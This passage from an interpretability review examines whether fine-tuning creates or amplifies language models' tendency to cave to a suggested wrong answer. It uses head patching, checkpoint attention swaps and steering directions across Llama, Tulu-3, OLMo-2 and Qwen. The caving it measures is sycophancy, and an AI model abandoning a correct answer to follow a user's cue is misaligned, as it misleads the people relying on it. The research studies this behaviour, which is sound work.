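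The researchers chose the heads on tuned models, but this matters less here than in a comparison of head effects. The choice favours heads that tuning might have strengthened, where a change was most likely, so selection can't explain why the test found no change. A fall in Gemma's caving rate would have been hard to interpret, because the rate started at 100 percent and any disturbance could only lower it. The test also covered only six heads, and tuning may have changed others.

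### Retraining the base model on a little data

How quickly a model learns a behaviour is also evidence about whether it already had the necessary parts. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) studied this in models whose original abilities they knew. They built some of these models with Tracr, a library that converts a program into transformer weights. One model counted how often a particular letter appeared in a string, and they fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In some of the training data, the two counts always differed by the same amount, so the model could get the right answer by adding a constant to the old count.

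They also trained small transformers on strings from an artificial grammar. In both settings, fine-tuning rarely changed the original ability much and usually added a small transformation on top, which they call a wrapper. Pruning a few weights or neurons could make a model return to its old task. They also tested what they call reverse fine-tuning, training the fine-tuned model on its original data again, and the old ability returned within a few gradient steps.

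Jain and colleagues built the original abilities, so for the compiled models they didn't have to find the mechanism by ranking components, and the selection problem hardly arises. But they also made the old ability useful for the new task. Their results show that fine-tuning can work this way, and that a behaviour can seem to disappear while the computation behind it survives. They don't show how often this happens in large language models, where nobody knows in advance what pretraining supplied.

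Gupta and colleagues make a similar argument about a real model, the Llama-3.1-8B base, which began to cave after training on 200 ordinary assistant examples. They trained it for 50 steps with LoRA, a method that learns a small correction to the existing weights. Tulu-3's full supervised training used 939,000 examples. On the fixed set of questions, on which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had flipped, caving reached 0.86 to 0.94 across three samples of training data, against 0.80 for the version with full supervised training. The result also held on items chosen before they ran any model, where the cue raised the probability of the cued option by 0.47 in both versions.

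The eight heads that accounted for 54 to 73 percent of the new models' flips were chosen using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This is less circular than ranking heads on the new models, because the new models' noise and changes specific to their training could not affect the choice. The choice still isn't entirely independent, because Instruct has the same base and had flipped on every question in the patching test. The heads' share might be lower on questions where only the new models flip.

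The training could still have changed the eight heads, since LoRA adjusted every attention and MLP layer. But the researchers also produced caving in the base model without changing any weights. They collected the flips caused by the eight ordinary exchanges described earlier, or by three multiple-choice examples placed before the question, and patched the three readers and three writers:

| Heads patched in the base model | Flips reversed, dialogue turns | Flips reversed, multiple-choice examples |
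|---|---|---|
| Three readers and three writers | 53% | 60% |
| Writers alone | 48% | 54% |
| Readers alone | 2% | 3% |
| Six random heads, average of ten sets | 2% | 1% |

This is some of the best evidence against installation in these experiments. The weights are the pretrained ones, the base model caves once the context helps it answer in chat format, and the base model's results did not influence the list of heads. Choosing the heads on a tuned model would, if anything, make them look weaker in the base model. The result also shows that the list is incomplete, because 40 to 47 percent of the flips remain after the patch and could depend on other heads.

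Readers account for very little of the effect, although their attention to the cued letter rises with training. The models trained on 200 code examples caved about as much as the full version, but their readers attended to the cued letter on only 24 to 35 percent of items, compared with 55 percent in the full version. A study that tracked only the readers' attention would have misjudged how much these models' behaviour had changed.

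### Following the behaviour through training

Comparing a base model with a finished assistant shows only the combined effect of several stages of training. Some developers also publish the checkpoints in between, so researchers can see when the behaviour changes. Yao and colleagues measured it at each available stage, from the base model through supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation to the released version, while varying who made the suggestion. Every base model already gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source, and ranked the sources in the same order as its tuned versions did. Later training changed how much weight each source received.

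They measured only answers and chose no heads, so selection circularity can't affect the result. For the same reason, the result can't show whether the same heads respond to a professor's suggestion at every stage.

Gupta and colleagues compared checkpoints from before and after the final reinforcement-learning stage in Tulu-3 and OLMo-2. The cue's effect on the probability of the wrong option rose in 12 of 13 tests, and 11 of the increases remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The largest increase was 0.116, and most were below 0.08. The effect did not rise in Tulu-3 at 70 billion parameters, but this stage had changed that model's weights 45 times less than those of the 8-billion version, so the test provides little evidence about reinforcement learning at that size.

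The amount of cue-following also depends on the tuning recipe. On matched items, Meta's instruction-tuned model followed cues less than the final Tulu-3 model did, by 0.15 to 0.16, although both were tuned from the same base model. A study of one pipeline therefore can't establish what tuning does in general.

### Swapping attention patterns between successive checkpoints

To find out what had changed in the final stage, Gupta and colleagues made each checkpoint use the other's attention. They ran the same prompt through both and recorded the attention weights. Then they reran one checkpoint, the receiver, with the recorded weights of the other, the donor, in six middle layers. Every head in those layers attended where the donor's heads had attended, while everything else came from the receiver. The measure is

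M = (receiver with swap − receiver) / (donor − receiver)

where each term is the average rise in the probability of the cued option. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cue adds 0.40 before the final stage and 0.46 after it. If the earlier checkpoint reaches 0.443 with the later one's attention patterns, M is 0.043/0.06, or 0.72. An M of 1 would mean that the swap had moved the receiver all the way to the donor's level.

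The six layers lie directly below the lowest layer that contains a reader. On held-out questions with a suggested answer, the researchers found:

| Layers swapped | Tulu-3-8B, M in each direction | OLMo-2-7B, M in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| Six middle layers | 0.72 and 0.73 | 0.61 and 0.62 |
| The three reader layers | −0.29 and −0.27 | 0.53 and 0.52 |
| Layer 17, which holds the main writer | 0.68 and 0.64 | no separate writer layer |
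| Six middle layers and layer 17 | 0.88 and 0.89 | no separate writer layer |

The swap moved 61 to 73 percent of the difference in either direction, and uncued answers stayed correct. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 57 and 54 items and the difference in the denominator was small, but every confidence interval excluded zero.

#### The control rule that failed

Swapping attention in any six layers might disturb a model enough to change its answers. The researchers therefore required in advance that the middle layers move more than twice as much of the difference as the strongest control set containing no middle or reader layer. Tulu-3 did not meet this requirement. Two of its random sets included layer 17 and moved 0.63 to 0.74 of the difference, as much as the middle layers did. The ten sets that avoided the middle, reader and writer layers moved between −0.29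 and 0.14 of it.

This is the same problem as the contaminated control pool in the previous section, with layers in place of heads. The rule had excluded the readers' layers but not the main writer's. The researchers noticed this only after seeing the results. They then specified a second round of controls in advance, with 20 new random sets per model family that avoided all three kinds of layer. Each set moved less than 0.3 of the difference in both directions. With 20 sets, the rank p-value for the middle layers is 1/21, or 0.048, in each family.

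The second round supports the claim that in Tulu-3 the middle layers and the writer's layer together carry the difference, while the sampled layers elsewhere do not. It doesn't support the original claim that the middle layers are special, because layer 17 alone does nearly as well. The new exclusion also came from results on the same items. A test on two held-out types of cue gives partly independent support. The swap moved 0.48 to 0.78 of the difference in the three cases with a measurable difference, and 45 of 48 control results stayed below 0.3. The largest exception, at 0.47, was again in Tulu-3.

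#### Whether the choice of layers favours one checkpoint

The swap replaces the attention of every head in a layer and runs in both directions, so no choice of heads could bias the comparison toward the later checkpoint. The readers determined which layers counted as "middle", but for Tulu-3 they came from Meta's instruction-tuned model, which is neither of the checkpoints being compared. Selection on one model therefore matters little here, and the failed control rule is the more serious weakness.

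Swapping the pattern doesn't show whether the heads' own weights changed or only the input they receive. When the researchers swapped queries, keys and values separately, swapping the queries moved the largest share, 0.46 to 0.57, but the queries could have changed only because the input did.

The experiment also suggests that most of the final stage's change took place outside the chosen readers. Adjusting only the three readers' attention to the cue moved none of the difference in Tulu-3 and 36 to 37 percent of it in OLMo-2. Comparing the readers' strength before and after this stage would have missed most of the change.

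Both checkpoints in the swap had already been through supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, so the result can't show whether the middle layers' role came from pretraining. To test this, the researchers scaled those layers' attention to the cue in the pretrained models, using plain text. In the Llama base model, the cue raised the probability of the wrong option by 0.05 with that attention removed, 0.18 at its natural level and 0.23 at four times that level. In the OLMo-2 base model, the increases were 0.02, 0.32 and 0.32. The layers already affected cue-following before any tuning, which is more consistent with tuning having amplified their role than having installed it.

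### Using a direction estimated before training

Instead of choosing heads, a researcher can look for a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to the behaviour. Gupta and Gupta did this for context grounding, using their instruction-tuned starting model before training any other version. At one layer, they averaged the activations on items where the model followed the prompt and subtracted the average on items where it followed its memory. They added the resulting direction to the starting model's activations while it answered, or subtracted it from the trained models' activations. As a control, they used random directions of the same size.

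The table gives the share of known facts on which the model gave only the prompt's answer:

| Model | Intervention | With the direction | With a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, starting model | Add | 56.9% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B after supervised training on conflicts | Subtract | 26.7% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B after DPO | Subtract | 42.5% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B after DPO | Subtract | 49.3% | 65.5% |
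| Qwen2.5-7B after DPO | Subtract | 52.6% | 70.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B after DPO, layer 15 | Subtract | 59.5% | 79.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B after DPO, layer 21 | Subtract | 78.0% | 79.8% |

Subtracting the direction suppressed the gains from both kinds of training, but this test has the same weakness as ablating heads only in the tuned model. The starting model followed the prompt on 46.7 percent of its known facts with no intervention. After the subtraction, the supervised model did so on 26.7 percent, on a slightly different set of items. The subtraction removed more than training had added, so it must also have removed some ability the starting model had. Gupta and Gupta report adding the direction to the starting model but not subtracting it there. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether the gain depends on the direction more than the original behaviour did.

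Adding the direction is the stronger test, because the starting model has had none of the later training. On 137 known facts, the starting model followed the prompt 64 times without the direction and 78 times with it, while the DPO model did so 104 times. The direction therefore recovered 14 of the 40 extra answers, or 35 percent. Adding more of it recovered 16, or 40 percent, but shifted the model's next-token probabilities by more than the researchers' limit for side effects. Rewording the prompt to ask for the opinion of a person in the passage raised the starting model's count to 76 with no change to the activations, so the model could clearly do more than it usually did.

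The other 65 percent could come from the trained model using the same direction more strongly, in a way that one push at one layer can't reproduce, or from something that training created. Gupta and Gupta also estimated a new direction in each of several trained models and found it closely aligned with the original, with cosine similarities of 0.915 to 0.984 at 1.5 billion parameters, where 1 means identical. They acknowledge that a stable direction doesn't rule out new computation elsewhere in the model.

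Because they estimated the direction before training, noise in the trained models could not shape it. Like choosing heads on a base model, this leans towards finding reuse. They chose the layer separately, using how well a simple classifier could read the behaviour from the activations for the 1.5-billion model. For the 3-billion model, they searched all the layers for an effect and checked for overfitting by splitting the items in half. The choice of layer made a large difference in the Llama rows, where the same subtraction worked at layer 15 and did almost nothing at layer 21.

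Gupta and colleagues estimated a direction from training by subtracting the base model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's. This selects on what changed, but they used only prompts without cues, so the direction was not fitted to caving. They added the direction to the Llama-3.1-8B base at layer 12, at the position where the answer begins. On the 120 test items, caving rose from 0.18 to 0.87, above the fine-tuned model's 0.78, and a random direction had no effect. But the steered model was much worse at answering the uncued questions, with 40 percent correct against 79 percent.

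All six reader and writer heads are in layers 15 to 20, above the intervention, and they kept their pretrained weights. Changing the input to the later layers was therefore enough to produce as much caving as in the tuned model. Patching the six heads in the steered model would show how much of that caving passes through them.
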